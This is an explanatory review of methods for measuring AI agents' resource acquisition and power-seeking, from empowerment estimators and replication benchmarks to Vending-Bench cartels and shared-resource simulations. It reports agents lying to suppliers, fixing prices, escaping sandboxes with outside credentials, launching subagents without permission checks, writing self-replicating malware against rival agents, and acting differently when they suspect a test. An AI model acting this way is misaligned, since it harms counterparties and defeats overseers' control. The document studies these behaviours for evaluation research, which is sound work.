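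The evidence on how well EELMA handles reworded text is mixed. In the main results, its errors were small in both games, and in the Tower of Hanoi it was off by 0.13 bits while counting was off by 0.44. But in an appendix, EELMA's average for the reworded Tower of Hanoi fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. Counting gave 0.082, which is also poor but closer. Song and colleagues conclude in the appendix that EELMA handles rewording only partially, and better in Gridworld. This is worrying for a method meant for text, though the model they used for rewording may have garbled some of the arrangements.

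In another test, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimated empowerment directly from a definition and some statistics about each state. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, but the prompt specified a score from 0 to 10 rather than a number of bits, so some of that gap may be a difference of scale.

When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agent's estimated effective empowerment fell, as expected, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules of the games hadn't changed, so the drop came from the agent using the same options less effectively.

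### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues ran four models on four sites from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents do tasks on working copies of websites. They hypothesized that empowerment could stand in for general capability. An earlier proof by Myers and colleagues gives some support for this, but the proof assumes, among other things, that goals are spread evenly over all possible states, and real users' goals are not.

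The table gives EELMA's estimate and the share of tasks solved for three of the models.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
| Shop | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

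Song and colleagues compare empowerment with a reward that shrinks with every step the agent takes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 to 0.94 on the GitLab, Reddit and shop administration sites. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, where they suspect that reasoning about prices limited the agents' performance. The choice of reward also matters, because an agent can solve more tasks than another and still have lower empowerment. OpenAI's o3 solved 99 tasks in total, compared with 92 for GPT-4o, but it took more steps on most sites and had lower empowerment on all four.

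Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. With 16 points, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. Simpler measures did worse; the variety of pages an agent visited, for example, had a correlation of 0.16. EELMA's weak pooled correlation suggests that its scores from different environments aren't comparable, so a monitor would do better to compare an agent with its own past on the same site than with an agent working elsewhere.

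The other realistic test was τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their performance. On retail tasks the order reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of the time, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid tool calls. Each invalid call returned its own error message, so actions predicted later observations very well, which raised the score, as in the example of the thousand meaningless log lines.

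Leaving the test environment also raised the score. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 43 of 106 runs on the Reddit tasks, mostly for the real Reddit website. Song and colleagues think the model confused the test copy of Reddit with the real site, and they treat the resulting empowerment as artificially inflated because it didn't help with the task. That is a fair objection to empowerment as a measure of capability. An investigator concerned about accumulation might still want to know that an agent had left its sandbox, but would then have to find out whether it had gained anything, since many of the visits were to blank pages.

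### The login experiment

The result most directly relevant to accumulation comes from a modified version of the shop-administration site. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically. Song and colleagues turned this off, so the agent had to find a page of usernames and passwords and enter the right ones before it could do its task.

GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20. When Song and colleagues averaged the scores within each run, the mean was 0.268 bits for valid username and password entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

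EELMA was given no definition of a login, and the agents received no reward for logging in. This suggests that an auditor could detect gained access by scoring every action in a log and inspecting the highest-scoring ones, without listing in advance all the ways an agent might get into something. Song and colleagues propose this as a preliminary screen. It would flag access rather than power-seeking. In this experiment the access was proper, since the agent's instructions gave the address of the password page and the task required logging in.

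Several details make the result weaker than the averages suggest. Valid usernames had the highest mean, 0.448 bits per entry, compared with 0.210 for valid passwords, although a username alone doesn't give access to anything. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant, and there were only 22 invalid ones. The negative mean for invalid entries can't be a true value, so part of the gap between valid and invalid entries is estimation error. A working alarm would also need known rates of missed logins and false alarms, which can't be determined from a difference between averages.

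Another difficulty is that the formula scores an action by how much it changes what usually follows from that page, not by how many options it opens. In the earlier example, where the agent gets the password right half the time, a wrong password also scores 1 bit, because it makes the error message certain. If the agent is right three times in four, the right password scores 0.42 bits and a wrong one scores 2. In real runs, an agent that fails can try again and get in, so what follows a wrong password is less distinctive. But an agent that never fails would still score 0 for logging in. Comparing the empowerment of the states before and after a login might work better, since access should widen what the agent goes on to do.

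### Later estimators and newer models

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment from existing logs. The method learns 50 "skills", or ways of acting, and adjusts them to make it as easy as possible to tell from later states which skill the agent was using. The paper tests this on simulated robots, not text. The resulting maps look sensible, with high empowerment at maze junctions, low empowerment in dead ends, and a sharp drop at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent somewhere random. An adaptation of EELMA gave reasonable but noisy estimates in these environments and captured only coarse trends. This is some evidence about the two-score approach, but it doesn't test EELMA on language.

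This method can recover options that the logs barely show, but only with suitable settings. In one dataset, a simulated ant near a ball almost always dribbled it. When Garg and colleagues tied the skills too closely to the logged behavior, estimated empowerment dropped at the ball, even though the ant had the most choices there. With a looser tie, the estimate peaked around the ball. An analyst with logs of agents that hold credentials but hardly use them would have to choose how closely to tie skills to the logs without knowing where empowerment should be highest.

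In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek potential empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents learned to make tools and build shelters at night. Because an agent can get a high score by changing things that don't matter, Ji and colleagues counted only changes to its inventory. A similar restriction on EELMA would stop error messages from counting as control.

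*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses language models to estimate the empowerment of the person being helped rather than of the agent. If a model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, the programmer's typing has little influence on the result, so the assistant should write that text.

The newest models in Song and colleagues' experiments, o3 and Google's Gemma 3, date from the first half of 2025. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from that year. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested information-theoretic limits on wealth growth in small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, but this is a different quantity from empowerment. Song and colleagues' figures probably don't carry over to newer models. A stronger agent can reach more states, which should raise its score, but it also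 makes fewer mistakes, so a successful login would stand out less.

### What a group version would need

Song and colleagues tested agents one at a time. To score a group, an analyst would have to replace the single action with the members' joint action, and the single observation with a record of what each member could see. WebArena allows up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) per observation, so a record of 400 agents at one moment could reach about 1.6 million tokens.

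The group would also need far more data. If each agent chooses among ten kinds of action, two agents have 100 combinations at each step and five have 100,000. EELMA doesn't have to list them all, but it can only learn from combinations similar to those in the logs. A run with 20 agents also counts as only one run of the group. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, at least for single agents. Training the estimator took about four hours on one graphics processor, and on WebArena it added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs.

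Scoring each agent separately requires an assumption about how the others behave. The easiest option is to use their logged behaviour, but this can credit the wrong agent. Suppose an operator tosses a coin and, on heads, tells one agent to post "go" and another to open a door. If the first agent's recorded observations omit the instruction, EELMA would give that agent 1 bit of influence over the door, because its post perfectly predicts whether the door opens. The analyst could rule this out by randomising one agent's actions while leaving the others alone, which is feasible in a sandbox but rarely on a live platform. Scoring the agents' joint action also avoids this mistake because it includes the action of the agent that opened the door.

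*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* shows another reason not to rely on individual scores. In its simulated flock of 125 agents, average individual empowerment fell steadily as ordinary flocking rules aligned the agents' headings. Adding up the members' scores would have shown a decline just as the flock became more coordinated. Agents far apart had almost no effect on one another, so most pairs could be ignored. For language-model agents, the analyst might similarly skip pairs that share no account, file or message channel. However, the flock's designers had equations for how its members move, which nobody has for agents that browse and write.

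Like the single-agent method, a group version of EELMA wouldn't measure influence over what other agents believe or decide, and it wouldn't count options that the group never uses. Before using a group version on real logs, researchers could test it on something like the two-key door, where they can calculate the right answer.

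## What do tests of resource acquisition and power-seeking measure, and do they cover groups?

EELMA can only score behavior that happens to appear in a log. In a test, an evaluator sets up the situation, for example by leaving a password where an agent will find it, and watches what the agent does. Most tests of resource acquisition involve one agent. The few with several agents mostly score how well the agents do an assigned job, so they provide little evidence about what resources a group would acquire without being asked to.

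### How the tests are built

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to pay a $40 invoice from an account that holds $100. A file on the agent's computer contains the password to another account, which holds $10,000. If the instructions also tell the agent to collect as much money as it can, the test measures capability, which here means whether the agent can find the file, log in and move the money. If the instructions mention only the invoice, the test measures propensity, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent takes the money anyway. A score of 0% on the propensity test is hard to interpret without the capability test, because the agent may have missed the file.

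The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent needs the extra money. An agent that uses the password when the first account is empty is breaking a rule to finish its job. If that account holds $100, the agent is taking money the job doesn't require, which is much closer to power-seeking. A test that only counts how often agents use the password wouldn't distinguish these cases.

### From adventure games to self-replication

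*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early large test of power-seeking built from 134 text-based choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. A language model labeled the scenes for harmful behavior and for gains in power, including economic and social power. The benchmark compares an agent's total on these labels with that of a player who chooses at random. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. The benchmark is closer to a propensity test than a capability test, since an agent can pursue points without being told to seek power. But the games' writers decided which choices exist and which are rewarded, so a high score may partly reflect their storytelling preferences.

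In the same year, ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR, tested whether agents were capable of acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of 12 tasks.

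RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks replication into smaller parts. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new machines and staying there. The models tested could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. Identity checks matter for obtaining money as well as compute, because banks and exchanges run similar checks on new customers.

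RepliBench counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. By that standard, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best ones now would probably score higher.

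### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) scores money directly, though it was originally designed to test whether an agent could keep doing simple work sensibly over a long period. Each part of running a vending machine is easy, but agents often got worse as the run went on. Backlund and Petersson also point out that the job involves the ability to acquire capital, which has both good and harmful uses.

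The current version, Vending-Bench 2, comes from the startup Andon Labs. An agent gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. It looks for products online, bargains with suppliers by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added complications such as suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days. An agent that did nothing would therefore run out of money after 250 days. Its instructions are to maximize profit, and it has no user to help it.

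The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By late July, Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,182, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times Opus 5's average.

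A final balance measures only the money an agent holds at the end. It leaves out unsold drinks and any hold the agent has gained over other businesses. It also counts a dollar saved by careful buying the same as a dollar kept by refusing a refund. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, makes the more general point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds. It notes that some newer business simulations trace gains and losses to particular actions. An investigator would need that tracing to separate honest profit from the rest.

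### Cartels in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know their rivals are AI systems. In a round on July 24, 2026, the evaluators used human names to hide which model ran each machine. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

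Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol got an edge. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol undercut them both by cutting its price to $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64.

Claude models had often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in earlier Arena runs, according to William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Anderson works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Anthropic traced the behavior to two parts of Claude's training, one specific to business and one meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson says the behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without those parts.

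Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. The larger change was in deception and power-seeking, which Andon Labs had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but not in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also made less money. These results fit Anthropic's explanation reasonably well, but successive models usually differ in many ways, so a cleaner test would compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they received the suspect training.

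The improvement didn't carry over to the next model, Fable 5, which Andon Labs reported on twelve days later in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But the power-seeking tactics also returned. In one run, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The return of these tactics supports Anthropic's explanation if Fable 5 received the training that Opus 4.8 went without; otherwise, something else can produce the same behavior.

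The score does not measure influence over rivals. If the wholesale plan had worked, Fable 5 would have gained such influence, but its bank balance would have shown only the extra profit.

### What system cards report

Developers publish a system card when they release a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic released its latest models on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

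The published result closest to resource acquisition concerns access rather than money. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and the agent could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because the sandbox was weakened, the test mostly measures propensity. It resembles the case in the invoice example where the first account is empty, since the agent breaks a boundary to finish its task. The test doesn't show whether the agent would also take things it had no use for.

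Anthropic also monitors what its models do in real work inside the company. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents, helper agents that work for it, with permission checks switched off. Together with cases of working around safety filters and broken permission controls, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs), which could still mean nearly 1,000 cases in every ten million. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. This evidence doesn't depend on an artificial scenario, and it is relevant to groups because launching subagents is one way a single agent becomes a group.

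Anderson argued on August 26, 2026 that evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. He wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card.

Taken literally, this was already slightly wrong. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included results for several agents working together on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* reports that a team of subagents scored 93.3%, higher than any single-agent version. The September card, published six days after Anderson's post, had a whole section on multi-agent work, including a team version of the ProgramBench benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses one part of the November card's alignment assessment under the heading "The Anti-Swarm",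 which suggests that Anthropic now examines groups for safety as well as performance.

Anderson's broader complaint is better supported. BrowseComp measures whether a team finds answers, and a team could get a perfect score without gaining any money or access. The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models shows that their card had a section on Vending-Bench, a benchmark that counts money. Anthropic dropped that section from the September card as it added tests of teamwork. All these examples come from one company, so they are no evidence that OpenAI or Google test groups for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

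### Why individual scores do not add up

Suppose renting a server takes five steps, such as opening an email account, passing an identity check and making a payment. An agent has a 60% chance of success at each step and has to stop if it fails, so it completes all five in 8% of attempts. If ten such agents each work alone, there is a 55% chance that at least one gets the server. If they share what they have after every step, so that all ten can continue from any one agent's success, the chance rises to 99.9%.

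| Arrangement | Chance of getting the server |
|---|---|
| One agent | 8% |
| Ten agents working alone | 55% |
| Ten agents that share progress after each step | 99.9% |

These numbers assume that one agent's failures don't make another's more likely. RepliBench's ten attempts correspond to the middle row. They show what ten isolated copies could achieve, which makes them a crude group score that leaves out the gain from sharing.

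Copies of one model may well fail together, which complicates propensity scores too, because the same individual score can mean different risks for a group. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 3.1% chance of taking a credential, the figure from the sandbox test. If 100 agents decide independently, about three take one on average, and there is a 96% chance that at least one does. If all 100 always make the same choice, the average is still about three, but there is a 3.1% chance that all of them take a credential and a 96.9% chance that none does. Independent choices are usually worse for security when agents can share passwords, since one theft is enough, but identical choices are worse when the concern is a mass theft from 100 separate accounts.

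Anderson thinks failures are likely to be strongly correlated. Agents can pick up bad ideas from each other, as happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, or they can all read the same misleading file in a shared environment. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organizations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Finally, he cites a proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each agent in it does.

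Testing an agent alone also can't show how it behaves toward rival agents. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents in one codebase and gave them slightly different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

Adding up three agents' solo scores would probably overstate what they could earn in the Arena, which is the opposite of the problem in the server example. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone but made about $7,000 in the July round. Some of the difference may be luck, since that was only one round, but three sellers at one location do have to share customers. The Arena also ranks its agents against each other, so the winner's balance doesn't show how the group did. The three July balances add up to about $17,600. To tell whether that is high for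 a group, an evaluator would have to run the Arena with the same agents both with and without email between them.

### Agents that recognize the test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested than if it believes the money and the people are real. This mainly affects propensity tests. An agent that passes an identity check has shown that it can, whatever it believed, though it might fail on purpose to look weak.

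Models are recognizing tests more often. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also checks for unspoken suspicion: an investigator examines the model's internal activity during a behavioral audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test shaped the model's actions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, which means the judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

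The published figures give little support to the idea that the newer models stay in the sandbox only because they recognize the test.

| Model | Used things outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher for awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about six times as often, so awareness as Anthropic measures it can't explain most of the difference. However, the two columns come from different tests, and awareness may have been higher in the sandbox than in the audits. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

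Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. An agent that thinks it is in a game has less reason to care what happens to its competitors, so some of the lying in the Arena may be a kind of play. Agents also mistake real situations for tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify attacking them. When an agent recognizes a test, its score could therefore be too low or too high. Evaluators could run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and report the difference.

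### When making money is the task

Vending-Bench agents make money because their instructions tell them to. In the Arena, the prompt also threatens underperforming agents with shutdown, according to notes on the Mythos Preview card under the title *Andon Labs*. Opus 5's balance of $11,182 is good evidence that it can run a small business, but no evidence that it would start one during an unrelated task such as booking flights.

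The tactics are a bit more informative, because the instructions to make a profit don't require an agent to lie to suppliers or make a competitor dependent on it, and winning doesn't seem to require it either. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, who cited Andon Labs' finding that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman's company makes GPT-5.5, so he had an obvious reason to publicize this result, but the finding came from Andon Labs. It suggests that the dishonest tactics reflect something about the Claude models and not only the rules of the game. Still, this is a propensity to cheat when told to win, and it might not carry over to an agent that hasn't been told to earn anything.

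To measure unprompted acquisition, an evaluator could change the goal of Vending-Bench from "make as much as possible" to "keep the machine stocked and end the year with $500". An agent might sensibly keep a few hundred dollars more in case a supplier fails, so the evaluator would have to decide in advance how large a reserve the job justifies. If agents built up thousands of dollars beyond that reserve, or took control of a rival's supply, their behavior would be much better evidence of power-seeking than any score on the current leaderboard.

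A group version would give the same modest goal to a set of linked agents and count what they hold collectively. It would also need a fair comparison. In August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, then compared them with agents that each searched separately. Anderson notes that the two arrangements found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens. Without that adjustment, gains from running more agents for longer could have been attributed to the forum. A test of accumulation could use the same design but count money and credentials instead of flaws. It would compare two sets with equal numbers of agents and equal token budgets, only one of which had a shared channel.

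## What do simulated populations of agents show about hoarding and unequal shares?

In a simulation, experimenters can give several agents a single supply of money, energy or computing time and record everything each agent takes. Many of these experiments use a common-pool resource, a shared supply that shrinks as each user draws on it. The standard example is a fishery, where each boat earns more by catching more, but the fish soon run out if the fleet catches them faster than they breed.

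The experiments below mostly show groups wasting a resource or one member dominating the rest. Neither result necessarily means that the group has accumulated anything. A fishing fleet that empties the sea may end up with no lasting gain, and a captain who steals another captain's fish changes the shares without adding to the fleet's total. Only one of the experiments, a pricing game, clearly lets a group gain at outsiders' expense.

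### A supply that grows back

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the first platform for testing whether language-model agents can share a resource that can run out. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run has five agents that use the same model, and each agent tries to take as much as it can and to survive. The group succeeds if the supply lasts. Only the most powerful models of the time managed this, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Agents did better when they could talk to each other.

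One possible explanation is that the agents don't foresee what happens if everyone acts as they do. Experimenters can test this by adding a sentence to the prompt that states how much each agent can take without shrinking the supply if they all take the same amount.

The survival rate measures only whether the resource lasts, so a run would still count as a success if one agent took nearly all that the group could take without depleting the supply and the other four held back. Piatti and colleagues examined inequality separately and found that one kind of disturbance to the groups made shares more unequal and sometimes ended cooperation.

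### Was the damage avoidable?

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that started half full, with 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In each run, all four agents used the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3). Each agent produced 7.25 kWh by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so it was 2.75 kWh short. It could draw on the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, and it had to buy any remaining shortfall from the grid at a high price.

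The reserve refills each day by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and *r* sets the speed. Renewal is zero when the reserve is empty or full and fastest when it is half full. Together the agents are 11 kWh short each night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only *r*, so that the fastest possible renewal was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day.

Whether the agents are using too much depends on how fast the reserve renews as well as how much they draw. Drawing 11 kWh a night is harmless if the reserve can regain 13.75 kWh a day, but drains it if renewal never exceeds 9.17 kWh. The study therefore measures a reserve gap, which is how far below half capacity the reserve ends each night, as a proportion of half capacity, averaged over 24 nights. If half capacity is 30 kWh, a night that ends with 15 kWh counts as 0.5, and a night that ends above 30 kWh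 counts as 0.

A gap still doesn't show whether the agents could have avoided it, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmark paths. In the first, a social planner chooses one policy for all four agents to get the best service for the group over time. In the second, called open access, each agent considers only its own service and responds to what the others do. Both calculations discount later service. With a discount factor of 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts about 60% as much as service now, and with 0.90, about 35%.

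| Reserve gap | Fastest renewal 10 kWh | Fastest renewal 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Social planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, discount factor 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve at or very near half full when renewal could keep up with demand, and drained it when renewal couldn't. In the scarcest condition, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, and at least 93% of the expensive grid energy came in the second half of the run. The planner's zero shows that this was avoidable. Each agent could have closed the shortfall by switching off only roughly half a kilowatt-hour a night. Unlike a raw total, the open-access row at 0.95 shows that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if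 they had cared enough about later rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like impatient optimizers, though they don't claim to have measured impatience inside the models. The description fits less well in a further test with faster renewal and higher demand, where the models' gaps were 0.63 to 0.72, while open access at 0.90 gives only 0.19. Agents that looked moderately impatient in the other setting look far more impatient in this one, so poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills may be a better explanation. More reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but had no clear effect on the other two models.

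Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maintain its own supply and a warning that heavy use lowers future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents can't see what the others have drawn, and they can't communicate, which GovSim had already shown to help considerably. They also can't hoard from the reserve, because each may request at most what it still needs that night. The experiment is good evidence of overuse, but the group finishes with less than it started with, and the reserve gap doesn't measure each agent's share.

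### What one powerful agent does to the group

In GovSim and the energy study, every agent has the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives agents unequal rights, adapting an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people in 2011. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, each agent can take up to $30, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the $120 maximum. The group can therefore take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

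Each agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of the total that all four agents leave. Taking another $3 earns an agent $1 but costs every agent, including itself, $0.75. The agent gains a net $0.25, while the group loses $2.

Borah compares this equal game with three unequal ones. In the first, a "boss" acts last, after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 limit. In the second, a "king" also acts last and can take everything that remains. In the third, the king also tells the others the size of the pool, which they can't check. Compared with the equal game, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by an average across eleven models of 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie.

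The GPT-4o-mini results show that an agent can dominate a group and still earn less than it would as an equal. In the equal game, the four agents earned about $258 each over 12 rounds. With a king, the pool collapsed in the first round, after the king took 96% of what the others had left. The group earned $42 in total, and the king got about $25 of it. The king's share rose from 25% to about 60%, but the amount it earned fell by 90%. Borah's equality score, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, fell from 0.999 to 0.653. An investigator who saw only that score would know that one agent had come out ahead, but not that it had also drastically cut its own earnings.

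With GPT-4o, by contrast, the king took little until the last round and then took a large part of the pool. All five runs survived. The prompt states how many rounds remain, so a selfish king has reason to wait until the end. Monitoring only through round 11 would have made the king look unusually restrained.

Borah reports that the pool tends to run out sooner when the leader takes a larger share (a correlation of −0.86), and concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines the group's fate. Part of this correlation is built in, because the rules end the game when a king takes nearly everything. Subordinates also contribute to depletion. When o3 played all the roles, the peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 68% of their turns, compared with 56% for the king.

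The word "king" might encourage greed, so Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels for two models. All five GPT-4o-mini runs still collapsed, and all five GPT-4o runs still survived. This makes role-play an unlikely explanation for those two models' results, but the rules still give the king its power. In the lying version, the king announced a false figure in 94% of rounds. The rules required an announcement and made lying advantageous, so this shows that models will take such an opportunity to lie, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would look for one.

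The comparison with people is weaker because the people played only once, while the models had up to 11 more rounds to play after the first and so had more reason to hold back. Human kings took $18.16 on average, compared with $17.40 for GPT-4o and $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini in the first round.

Borah's results also show that a benchmark must match the agents' goal. The study's efficiency score compares what the agents took with $720, the most they could take sustainably over 12 rounds. In the equal game, GPT-5 scored a perfect 1.0 and its group earned $925. GPT-4o took less and scored 0.81, yet its group earned $1,052. Under the payoff rule, a group would earn the most, $1,440, by taking nothing.

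### One agent per user

In practice, unequal shares may arise because each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios, comparing a team with one agent per user to a single agent, called a coordinator, that serves everyone.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens and have 100 million to share. The score is the total value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would produce.

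| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team whose agents can message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Team whose agents cannot | 7% | 2% |

The main problem was closer to neglecting work than to hoarding resources. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. A group's token record would look like heavy consumption, although its users got little from the work.

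Some agents took resources from others by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without agreement. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 itself judged whether there had been agreement, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against people's. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. So a group's score can improve because one agent took resources from another, and a total wouldn't show this.

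To see how evenly users fared, the study uses the Jain index:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

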